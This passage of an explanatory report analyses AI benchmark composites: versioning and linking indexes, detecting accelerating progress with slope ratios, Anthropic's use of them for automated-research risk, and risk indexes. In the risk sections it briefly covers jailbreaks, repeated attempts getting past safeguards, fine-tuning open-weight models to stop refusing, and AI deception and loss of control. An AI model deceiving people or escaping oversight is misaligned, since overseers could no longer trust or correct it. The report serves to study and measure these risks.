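| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) published Opus 5's score of 63 on 6 August, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the August scores for DeepSeek and Luna on his blog. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 53 in August, the same score that GPT-6 Astra received in September.

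Three tests account for about 3 of the 8 points Astra lost. On version 4.3 it scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 69% on AutomationBench-AA and 31% on GDP.pdf. These tests have weights of 10%, 5% and 10%, so they contribute 12.4 points to its total. They would have contributed 15.3 if Astra had matched its old average of 61 on them. The other 5 points it lost must come from AA-Briefcase and from changes to the weights and scoring of the remaining tests.

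Astra also moved from 2 points behind Opus 5 to 2 points ahead. Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone gives Astra a 1-point advantage in the total, since Opus 5 scored 49%. Halving the weight of GDPval-AA v2 probably helped too, because Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra did worse on that test than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A smaller update shows the effect of replacing tests more directly. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points on version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September, and by 6 points on version 4.3 five days later. The main change was the replacement of two tests with a combined weight of 15%. Astra led Sol by 19 points on the new Terminal-Bench and by 9 on AutomationBench-AA, and these two tests account for 2.4 points of its 6-point lead.

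Even a new grader can affect close rankings. For version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis switched three tests to a newer AI grader and updated τ³-Banking. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, which is more than the gap between Astra and Opus 5 in either version.

The firm had been planning many of the September changes for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches. Still, a publisher that changes its tests just after seeing an important model's scores will struggle to prove that the scores didn't influence the changes. Setting the update dates and selection rules in advance would remove most of the doubt.

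### Linking two versions

A publisher that can't re-run every model can run some of them on both versions and use these to convert the other scores. A simple conversion matches the averages and spreads of the shared models:

new = m₂ + (s₂/s₁) × (old − m₁)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the shared models' old scores, and m₂ and s₂ are those of their new scores. We can try this on six models from the June 2026 update. The old scores come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard from 7 June. The new ones come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which announced version 4.1 on 16 June. The means are 56.5 and 47.8, and the ratio of the standard deviations is 1.58.

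| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Version 4.1 score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | 49 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 45 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 40 |

The formula is about right for the two leading models, and its average error is about 2 points. It puts Gemini 9 points ahead of DeepSeek, when the actual gap is 2. The errors would probably be a little larger on other models, because the formula was fitted to these six. The MEO Advisors list also omits reasoning settings, so some of the differences could come from comparing scores obtained at different settings.

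MiMo-V2.5-Pro was ahead of DeepSeek on version 4.0 and behind it on version 4.1, so no other straight-line conversion could preserve the order. Version 4.1 raised the weight of agentic tests from 25% to 34%, so it measures a somewhat different mix of skills. Linking works well only when both versions measure nearly the same thing. Errors also build up over repeated links. If each link adds an independent error of 2 points, four links will typically produce a total error of 4 points.

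### Refitting the ECI

The ECI's item response model estimates a difficulty and slope for every test instead of using this single conversion formula. Saturated tests can stay in the data to place older models on the scale, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof".

Epoch AI sets the average raw difficulty of the ECI's tests to zero, so adding a hard test shifts all raw values down by the same amount. Rescaling to the anchor models removes this shift, so the final ECI values don't automatically fall.

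The method still needs enough models with scores on both sets of benchmarks being linked. Anthropic's internal ECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to a web profile of Epoch AI, few scores link Anthropic's benchmarks to Epoch AI's, so the internal values aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

Each refit can also move any model except the anchors. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* contains an edition with models up to December 2025, which we can compare with the edition that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

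| Model | Earlier edition (90% interval) | September 2026 (90% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | not yet released | 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9) | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4) | 153.1 (151.3 to 155.1) | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0) | 153.3 (151.7 to 155.1) | +1.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 89.9 (63.1 to 100.0) | 94.3 (82.8 to 102.7) | +4.4 |

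The revision to o1 is tiny compared with its interval. GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, so the earlier edition has no value for it. A revision of about a point to its value in a later edition wouldn't be surprising, because other recent models moved by about that much and GPT-5.5 Pro's interval is 6 points wide. GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Pro, but their order is uncertain in both editions because their intervals overlap heavily.

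A revision can come from new scores for the model itself, new scores for other models and tests, or a change of method. GPT-5.2 had only just come out when the earlier edition ended, and its interval has since shrunk from 8 points to 3.4, so new scores for the model probably explain much of its rise. Few people would still be testing Falcon-7B, a weak model from 2023, so its rise more likely comes from re-estimating the old tests. That rise shortens the measured distance from Falcon-7B to GPT-5 by 7%. The method may also have changed, since Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that Epoch AI stopped scoring each configuration separately and began using each model's best result.

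The publisher could separate these causes by fitting the index four times:

1. Fit the old data with the old method.
2. Fit the old data with the new method. The difference from the first fit is the effect of the method.
3. Add the new scores for every other model and test. The difference is the effect of re-estimation.
4. Add the new scores for the model in question. The difference is the effect of new evidence about that model.

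The four fits account for the whole revision, but the size of each part can depend on the order of the steps, so the publisher should state the order.

We can't use the two editions to measure how much the Bayesian fit changed ECI values, because both probably predate it. The earlier edition has the same lopsided intervals as the September one, with GPT-4o mini at 127.0 in an interval from 118.6 to 129.7. A Bayesian mean would usually lie closer to the middle of the interval. If the interval stayed the same, GPT-4o mini's score could drop by a point or two without any new evidence.

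Forecasters need a rule for such revisions. Manifold's question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official values at the end of the year, but the person settling it can adjust those values if their meaning has changed.

### How new tests can bend a trend

Replacing tests can make progress appear to speed up even when no skill is improving faster. Suppose agentic skills improve by 20 points a year and all other skills by 5. An index that gives agentic tests 25% of the weight will rise by 8.75 points a year. If new tests raise that weight to 50%, the index will rise by 12.5 points a year, or 43% faster.

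If the publisher links the two versions, the trend will bend upwards at the changeover. Re-running every model with the new weights removes the bend but makes the whole history steeper. A refitted index can bend like a linked one, because each model's estimate depends mostly on tests from its own period.

This kind of bias is plausible for AI because developers and benchmark makers often respond to the same demand. Epoch AI favours benchmarks close to economically valuable work, and developers have commercial reasons to train their models on such work. Epoch AI notes that faster growth in the ECI roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful results. Real progress would produce that pattern, but so would a growing share of tests of the newly trained skills.

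The opposite bias can occur when tests of a fast-improving skill saturate and are dropped without replacement. The composite then depends more on slower-improving skills, so its growth appears to slow. To check for either bias, an analyst can give each domain a fixed share of the weight and recompute the trend. The analyst can also run the same models on the old and new test sets for several months and compare the slopes.

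### What to archive

A publisher should keep enough material for others to reproduce an old edition and compare it with a new one:

- **Data snapshot.** Save a dated score table with the source, reasoning setting and test set-up for every score. Keep the models' answers as well, because they make regrading possible without new runs. Artificial Analysis regraded all models when the makers of CritPt improved its grading in November 2026.
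- **Code.** Save the program, software versions and random seeds, because repeated runs can disagree. The runs of *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) that placed the human groups differently also shifted some forecast dates by months or even years.
- **Version.** Put a version number on every chart and keep a dated list of changes to tests, weights, graders and anchors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does this for another of its databases, including changes to formulas and inclusion rules.
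- **Old scores.** Publish old and new values side by side instead of overwriting them. Artificial Analysis updates the scores on its website to the current version, so the linking example had to use another organisation's copy.
- **Uncertainty.** Keep the intervals for every edition and the estimated error of each link. For a Bayesian index, save the sets of plausible values too, so that others can compare pairs of models.

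## Using a composite to detect a change in the pace of progress

A composite whose scores stay comparable for years can show whether AI is improving faster than before. Safety researchers care about this because AI systems now help build their successors, which could sharply accelerate progress. Analysts usually measure a change of pace with the slope ratio, which is the rate of improvement after some date divided by the rate before it.

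### Fitting two joined lines

The analyst first decides which models to include. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by default includes only models that scored higher than every earlier release. This excludes small, cheap models, which are weak evidence of the limit of what developers can do.

Record scores are biased upward, as is the best score across several reasoning settings, and the bias grows with the number of releases. If scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, releasing twenty equally capable models instead of five raises the expected record by 1.4 points.

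The analyst then fits one straight line to the record scores, y = a + bt, where t is the release date. The alternative is a pair of lines that meet at a breakpoint τ:

y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + d after it, so the slope ratio is (b + d)/b. To estimate τ, a program tries many dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the pace changed. Epoch AI uses the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty of ln n for each parameter in a fit to n records. The second line adds two parameters, d and τ. With 12 records, it has to reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 34% to offset the penalty.

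Even when the second line passes this test, the slope ratio can be very uncertain, because it divides one estimate by another. Suppose the slope is 8 points a year before the break, with a standard error of 1.5, and 16 points a year after it, with a standard error of 4. If the two errors are independent, the ratio of 2 has a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 3.7. Joining the lines makes the ratio more uncertain, because an error in the height of the join pushes the two slopes in opposite directions. The interval also treats the breakpoint as known, although the analyst chose it because it gave the best fit.

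### How much an alarm tells us

Ho and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. In a typical run, they created 600 models over ten years. Capability rose linearly until 2027, then two, four or eight times as fast. Thirty benchmarks got harder at a steady rate throughout, and they scored each model on a random quarter of them. The researchers estimated capability from these scores, searched for a breakpoint among the leading models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold.

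With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on this delay, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, which surprised the researchers. The procedure detected an eightfold acceleration no sooner than a fourfold one. The delay may mostly depend on waiting for new models to appear. Random errors in the first few scores after the break may also set off many of the alarms, whatever the true pace.

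The false alarms make the second explanation plausible. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, the procedure still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that an alarm is correct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the procedure detects 90% of doublings. In 1,000 such situations, there would be 100 doublings and 90 correct alarms. The other 900 situations would produce 342 false alarms (38%), so 90 of the 432 alarms, or 21%, would be correct.

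| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of a real doubling if there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

An alarm therefore only doubles the initial 10% probability, while the absence of one cuts it to about 2%. The procedure is much better at ruling out an acceleration than at confirming one, so Ho and colleagues recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. They also suggest borrowing better methods from sequential testing, the branch of statistics for checking data repeatedly as they arrive.

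Real data are probably harder to work with than simulated data. In the simulations, each model had a single ability, and its scores came from the same S-curve that the researchers then fitted. Real benchmark results are affected by faulty questions, leaked answers and changes in scaffolding, any of which can look like a change in the pace of progress.

### The acceleration of 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the procedure on real scores from 2023 onwards, the best breakpoint was in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 capability units a year before it and 0.689 after it, or about 8 and 16 points a year on the ECI scale. The slope ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2, so it did not trigger an alarm. This is weak evidence against a doubling, because a threshold of 2 would miss about half of true doublings if estimates scatter evenly around the true value. Adding the sparse data from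 before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

To check what a forecaster would have predicted, Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the scores of the leading models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The line was slightly too low. They deliberately chose a date just before reasoning models appeared, as the hardest case for the forecast, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The test doesn't independently confirm the break because it uses the same scores as the breakpoint search, but it does show that the change was large enough to make a straight-line forecast too low.

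Developers might have produced a false acceleration by training for well-known benchmarks. To check, Ho and colleagues estimated capability separately from nine benchmarks that leading developers report and ten that they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, the steeper slope added about 0.45 units beyond the old trend between April 2024 and GPT-5's release in August 2025. Training for benchmarks would therefore explain only part of the acceleration, unless it affected the newest models much more than the average model.

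Oddly, the break comes several months before the first reasoning models. This may be because joined lines can't represent a sudden jump. Suppose progress stays at 10 points a year, apart from a one-off jump of 5 points. From six months before the jump to a year after it, the record rises by 20 points instead of 15. A fit with joined lines may then show a steeper slope that starts before the jump, although the underlying rate never changed.

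Epoch AI's analysis from April 2026 allows for jumps. It compares eight curves, from a constant rate to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and these lines don't have to meet. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early models and measured its errors on models from the following six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test.

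| Measure | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Faster progress |
| METR's time horizon, on a log scale | Tasks timed on skilled humans | Faster progress |
| Combined Math Index | Individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks | Faster progress |
| WeirdML V2 Index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | Constant rate fits best |

On the three measures that sped up, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

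Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on different versions of the data. One version used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of record-setting models. Another interpolated daily values between records, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in every version.

WeirdML V2 was the one measure that showed no acceleration, which could mean that the acceleration is narrow. Its tasks give a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and reward correct ones in training. Performance may have improved more slowly on tasks whose answers are harder to check. But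 WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration there.

### An index as part of a safety policy

Anthropic has used this method to help decide whether its models have crossed the risk threshold for automated AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy. As Anthropic quotes the policy, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably relate to automated research. Anthropic's example of a dramatic acceleration is a doubling, which would compress two years of progress into one.

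Anthropic used to rule out such abilities with a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. Models now pass nearly all of them. One task is to speed up a program that trains a language model. Anthropic considers a fourfold speed-up equivalent to four to eight hours of human work, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced slope ratios from the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. The company uses these ratios mainly to rule out an acceleration. Anthropic argues that AI assistance can't have sped up progress if overall progress hasn't sped up, but if it has, the company has to investigate the cause.

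This argument suits a method that is better at ruling out accelerations than at confirming them, but it doesn't cover cases where AI offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed from 14 points a year to 7 because good ideas had become harder to find, but AI assistance kept it at 14. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the slope ratio would still be 1.

Anthropic's version of the method differs from that of Ho and colleagues in two ways. It includes only Claude models that advanced the company's own frontier, each at its highest-scoring setting. It also places the break at each of the three models before the latest one in turn, rather than searching for the best breakpoint.

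For Mythos Preview, the slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With a break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Only one model comes after the second break, so that model's score alone determines the steeper slope.

The distance from the old trend is a steadier measure. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of it. If we assume that Opus 4.6 was on the line, the slope ratio with a single later model is

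1 + e/(bΔt)

where e is the later model's distance above the line, b is the old slope and Δt is the time between the two releases. For Mythos Preview this gives about 3.6. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the ratio would have been only 1.8, while the distance from trend would have fallen less sharply, from 5.8 points to 3.5.

### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5

Later cards provide more points with which to judge the break:

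| Model | AECI | Distance from the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) | 158.3 | +5.8 |
| Opus 4.7 (16 April) | 154.1 | +1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | on trend |
| Mythos 5 (9 June) | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | about +6 (estimated) |
| Opus 5 (24 July) | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | about +5 (estimated) |

The first three scores come from the card for Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for previous launches. The last two come from the card for Opus 5, where Anthropic describes both models as above the trend without saying by how much. We can estimate the distances by subtracting 1 point from the score of Opus 4.7, which places the old trend at about 153 in mid-April, and then extending the trend at 13.6 points a year. This mixes scores from different editions of the index, so the estimates could be wrong by 2 or 3 points.

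The estimates are still good enough to make the highest slope ratio implausible. If progress had continued at 4.3 times the old rate since Opus 4.6, Opus 5 would have been about 21 points above the trend. Instead, the models in the Mythos line and Opus 5 have stayed roughly the same distance above it, as we would expect after a one-off jump. When we refit the later line to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the slope ratio drops from 3.6 to about 2.1, and if the distance stays constant, the ratio will keep falling as more models come out. But with errors this large, the data can't distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting doubling of the pace.

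Anthropic's published ratios leave out Opus 5 because the company treats it as a non-frontier model. Opus 5 has the highest score so far, but its 0.8-point lead over Mythos 5 is well within the error. Anthropic does not regard its score as evidence of a further change of slope, though it calls the picture inconclusive. This finding is weaker than the original test required, because the index no longer rules out an acceleration and the question is now whether there has been another since Mythos Preview.

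The error bars are probably too narrow as well. Anthropic computes them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These samples overlap so much that their results vary less than results from different sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, this method gives intervals half as wide as they should be to reflect the chance involved in which benchmarks the company had. For Opus 5, doubling the width would give an interval of roughly 19 points.

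Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. Few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model like Mythos Preview precisely, and a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the model's score. The company tested the slope ratio by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by recomputing the index at each past release with only the data available then. It describes the ratio as relatively stable in one part of the card, but writes in the conclusion that the size of the bend varies significantly with such changes.

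### Separating AI's contribution from faster progress

A composite can show that models are improving faster, but not why. More computing power, more staff or one good idea could each cause the same acceleration. Anthropic therefore uses other evidence to argue that AI assistance did not double its pace of progress.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the advances that led to Mythos Preview, who confirmed that AI models had given them no significant help. This is also the evidence Anthropic can least support in public, because the details would reveal its research. It says it gave external reviewers more information.

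Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI help. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. The company estimates that this raises the overall pace of progress by less than a factor of 2, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It says that reaching a factor of 2 would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.

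We can work out what this implies by assuming that

pace multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

where ε is the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers' output. If a 40-fold productivity gain is needed to double the pace, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. But if ε were 0.4, a fourfold gain would speed up progress by 74%, and a gain of less than sixfold would be enough to double it. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends heavily on an elasticity that is hard to measure. The productivity figure is shaky too, since it comes from people's own impressions.

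In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, because it investigated claims that AI had helped but not cases where nobody had noticed any help.

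The index may also show an acceleration one generation late, because Mythos Preview's score reflects help from earlier models, and its own contribution can appear only in the scores of later ones. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, so by late July Opus 5 could have benefited from several months of its help. The company reports that AI assistance was by then speeding up its work meaningfully, mostly in engineering rather than in research judgement, but had not yet produced a sustained doubling of its overall pace.

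Much of the case still depends on Anthropic's judgement about its own models. For both Mythos Preview and Opus 5, the most important factor was that staff had used the model extensively and did not think it was close to replacing them. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about Mythos Preview than in its conclusion about any earlier model. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rates the risk from automated research as low.

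Outsiders can apply the slope-ratio method to public scores, but they can't reproduce the AECI without the unpublished benchmarks. They also can't read the interviews or examine most of the internal measures of research speed, which Anthropic withholds for competitive reasons. The number of evaluations behind a model's score also varies between cards, from 11 for Opus 4.8 to 40 for Opus 5 and 67 for Mythos 5. An outside reviewer who had the full score table could at least recompute the slope ratio with a fixed set of tests.

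### Can the scale create an acceleration?

Slopes mean something only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Suppose a composite rises by 8 points a year until it reaches 135 and by 16 points a year afterwards. Someone could define a new scale on which every point above 135 counts as half a point. All models would keep their ranks, but the slope would be 8 throughout and the acceleration would disappear. In general, replacing a capability C with a stretched version g(C) changes the slope ratio to

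new ratio = old ratio × g′(late)/g′(early)

where g′ is the amount of stretching at each part of the scale. The same method can turn steady progress into an acceleration.

The item response model behind the ECI does little to prevent this. It links gaps in capability to benchmark scores through a fixed S-curve, but each benchmark also has its own slope, which can offset most of the stretching. For example, a model 10 points above the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 has an expected score of 73%, and so does a model 5 points above the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 0.2. If we halve all the gaps at the top of the scale and double the slopes of the hard benchmarks, nearly all the predicted scores stay the same.

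Only the benchmarks that straddle the bend would fit worse. If a benchmark's difficulty is exactly where the gaps start to halve, and its slope is set midway between the old value and twice that value, its predicted scores change by at most 9 percentage points. A typical prediction in the original fit was off by about 10 points, so the difference would be hard to detect with one benchmark, although it might be detectable with many.

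Distances along the scale thus depend partly on the assumption that new benchmarks have slopes similar to those of old ones. The penalty in the original fit and the shared prior in Epoch AI's current method both push the estimates toward similar slopes. If recent benchmarks are steeper because their tasks are more alike in difficulty, the fit may exaggerate recent progress. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line alternative fit about equally well, and using it would be a partial check on whether the April 2024 break still appears with a different curve.

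The usual reply is that other measures agree. Ho and colleagues point out that METR found a similar change in time horizons. Their doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, which would be an acceleration by a factor of 1.75, close to Ho and colleagues' own estimate of 1.95. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, so stretching the ECI scale couldn't have caused METR's result.

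This is good evidence that something changed in 2024, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A logarithmic scale is also a choice, and measured in hours, even a constant doubling time is an acceleration. METR's result shows that the length of tasks AI can complete began to grow faster than its earlier exponential trend. Whether capability itself sped up depends on whether each doubling of task length represents an equal gain in capability.

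Epoch AI's three agreeing measures are also weaker evidence than three independent confirmations, because they cover many of the same models and the mathematics index draws on benchmarks that are also in the ECI. Epoch AI's tests may have different error rates, but with the earlier figures of a 10% prior, 90% detection and 38% false alarms, three fully independent alarms would raise the chance of a real acceleration to 60%, while three that always occurred together would raise it only to 21%. Counting WeirdML V2 as a fourth measure that gave no alarm would lower the 60% to 19% if it had a 90% chance of detecting a break, but only to 54% if it had a 50% chance.

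WeirdML V2 helps answer part of the objection. Epoch AI built the WeirdML V2 index with the same kind of S-curve as the mathematics index, yet progress on it was steady, so the S-curve doesn't automatically produce an acceleration.

A better test would compare how quickly two groups of models cross the same part of the scale. If ordinary models took 24 months to go from 130 to 140 and reasoning models took 10, reasoning models improved 2.4 times as fast, and stretching the scale between those two points would not change that ratio. Record-setters don't suit this test because each has to exceed the last, so the two groups' scores hardly overlap. Epoch AI's dataset of numbered releases would suit it better, because developers kept releasing ordinary models for a while after the first reasoning models appeared.

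## Building a composite of risk

A composite of risk, which is usually formative, needs different rules for combining its indicators than a composite of capability does. In a capability composite, a good result on one test can make up for a bad result on another, because the tests should all reflect the same ability. Dangers don't offset each other this way. A model that could help someone start an epidemic is still dangerous even if it is bad at cyberattacks. Risk also depends on things other than ability, such as whether the model's safeguards work and how many people can use it.

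### How much one severe danger should count

Suppose an analyst scores two models from 0 to 100 on four hazards:

| Model | Hazard scores | Mean | Root mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90, 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 45.8 | 90 |
| Second | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The mean ranks the second model as riskier, while the other two rules rank the first as riskier. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared score, so large scores count for more. All three rules belong to one family:

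M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x_K^p) / K)^(1/p)

The power mean equals the ordinary mean when p = 1 and the root mean square when p = 2, and it approaches the maximum as p grows. The ranking of these two models flips when p is about 1.6.

The maximum gives 90 both to a model whose only high score is 90 and to a model with scores of 90, 85, 85 and 85, although the second model is dangerous in four ways instead of one. Random errors also bias the maximum upward, just as they bias the best score across several reasoning settings. The root mean square avoids the first problem, since it gives 45.8 to the first model and 86.3 to the second.

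The analyst can choose p based on what a score means rather than by taste. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm from each hazard, and the analyst can then add the expected harms together.

Hazard scores out of 100 are rarely proportional to expected harm. If they were, the plain mean would be correct and the second model would be riskier. Suppose instead that every ten points doubles the expected harm. A score of 90 then stands for 512 units of harm, 40 for 16 and 10 for 2. The first model's total is 518 and the second's is 64. The first model remains riskier as long as every ten points raises expected harm by more than about 15%. The case for letting one severe danger dominate thus depends mostly on harm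 growing faster than the score. Some people would go further and count an irreversible catastrophe for more than its expected harm.

Nobody has reliable figures for most of these harms, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. A simpler rule is to set a limit for each hazard and treat a model as high-risk if it exceeds any of them. Averages can then help compare models that stay under every limit.

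### Ability, safeguards and exposure

A dangerous ability does harm only if somebody gets past the safeguards and uses it. A rough formula for one hazard is

expected harm = attempts × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the model's help is good enough × severity

Because these factors multiply, averaging ability with safeguards can give absurd results:

| Model | Help is good enough | Safeguards fail | Average | Product |
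|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, well guarded | 80% | 5% | 42.5% | 4% |
| Weaker, poorly guarded | 50% | 80% | 65% | 40% |
| Very strong, perfectly guarded | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Useless, unguarded | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The average gives 50% to two models that can't contribute to this harm. It also makes the second model look only 1.5 times as risky as the first, even though a single attempt is ten times as likely to succeed with the second.

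Multiplying the components can understate risk, because a measured failure rate of zero makes the whole product zero. A model may refuse all 200 requests in a test and still comply with a request the test did not include. A test that makes each request only once also overstates the protection against someone who keeps trying. If safeguards fail 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

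Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and can often train it to stop refusing requests. A risk composite should therefore treat the safeguards on such a model as if they fail nearly every time, regardless of the model's score on the refusal test.

### Two indexes of model risk

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that measures models' capabilities and safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first results, for the third quarter of 2025. The platform covers models from 15 developers in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control (an AI system escaping human oversight). It gives each model a Capability Score, a Safety Score and a Risk Index.

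The capability tests include WMDP, a quiz on knowledge that would help someone build weapons or attack computers, and CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles. The safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass its safeguards) and whether it is honest. Dishonesty serves as an early sign of loss-of-control risk, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

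Within a year, the record high on the Risk Index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These percentages are hard to compare if the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for the ECI. A record high also can't fall, even if newer models are safer. According to Concordia AI, the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families became riskier and then less risky in three of the four domains. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low indexes in all four.

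The choice of safety tests probably matters a lot. On SciKnowEval, a test of harmful biology requests, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the prompts, but only 15% did so on SOSBench-Bio, another such test. An analyst who used just one of them could judge biological safeguards very differently depending on which one they chose.

The summary doesn't explain how the platform turns the two scores into a Risk Index, but it does describe another method that needs no formula. A model is on the "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Most of the models on the frontier are reasoning models. This method avoids arguments about how to weight the scores, but the frontier always includes the most capable model, even if its safeguards are excellent, and the model with the lowest Safety Score, even if it has little capability. The frontier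 is therefore most useful as a list of models to examine.

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, uses a plain average. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes its Risk Index, which runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores being safer. It averages six tests:

- usefulness in answering virology questions that could serve good or bad purposes
- vulnerability to jailbreaks when the model works as an agent
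- overconfidence on hard academic questions
- willingness to state falsehoods under pressure, measured by a test called MASK
- deception and other unethical conduct in text-based scenarios
- harmful actions in text-based adventure games

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best (lowest) score when the index appeared, at 33.6. A model that scored 90 on the virology test and 10 on each of the others would average 23.3, so the index would rank it as safer than Opus 4.5, even though it might be the most useful model to someone planning a biological attack. Its root mean square, which gives high scores more weight, would be 37.9. With equal weights, a 30-point improvement in overconfidence also cancels a 30-point increase in help with virology.

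The index is still informative, because five of its six tests measure how a model behaves, and a model that often deceives or causes harm in games may be less trustworthy elsewhere. But "tendency to behave badly in tests" would describe most of its content more accurately than "risk". The index doesn't measure hacking skill or account for how many people use the model.

### When safety scores track capability

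Some safety tests may mainly measure general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They collected dozens of language models' scores on capability benchmarks and used the first principal component of those scores as each model's capability score. They then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that capability score.

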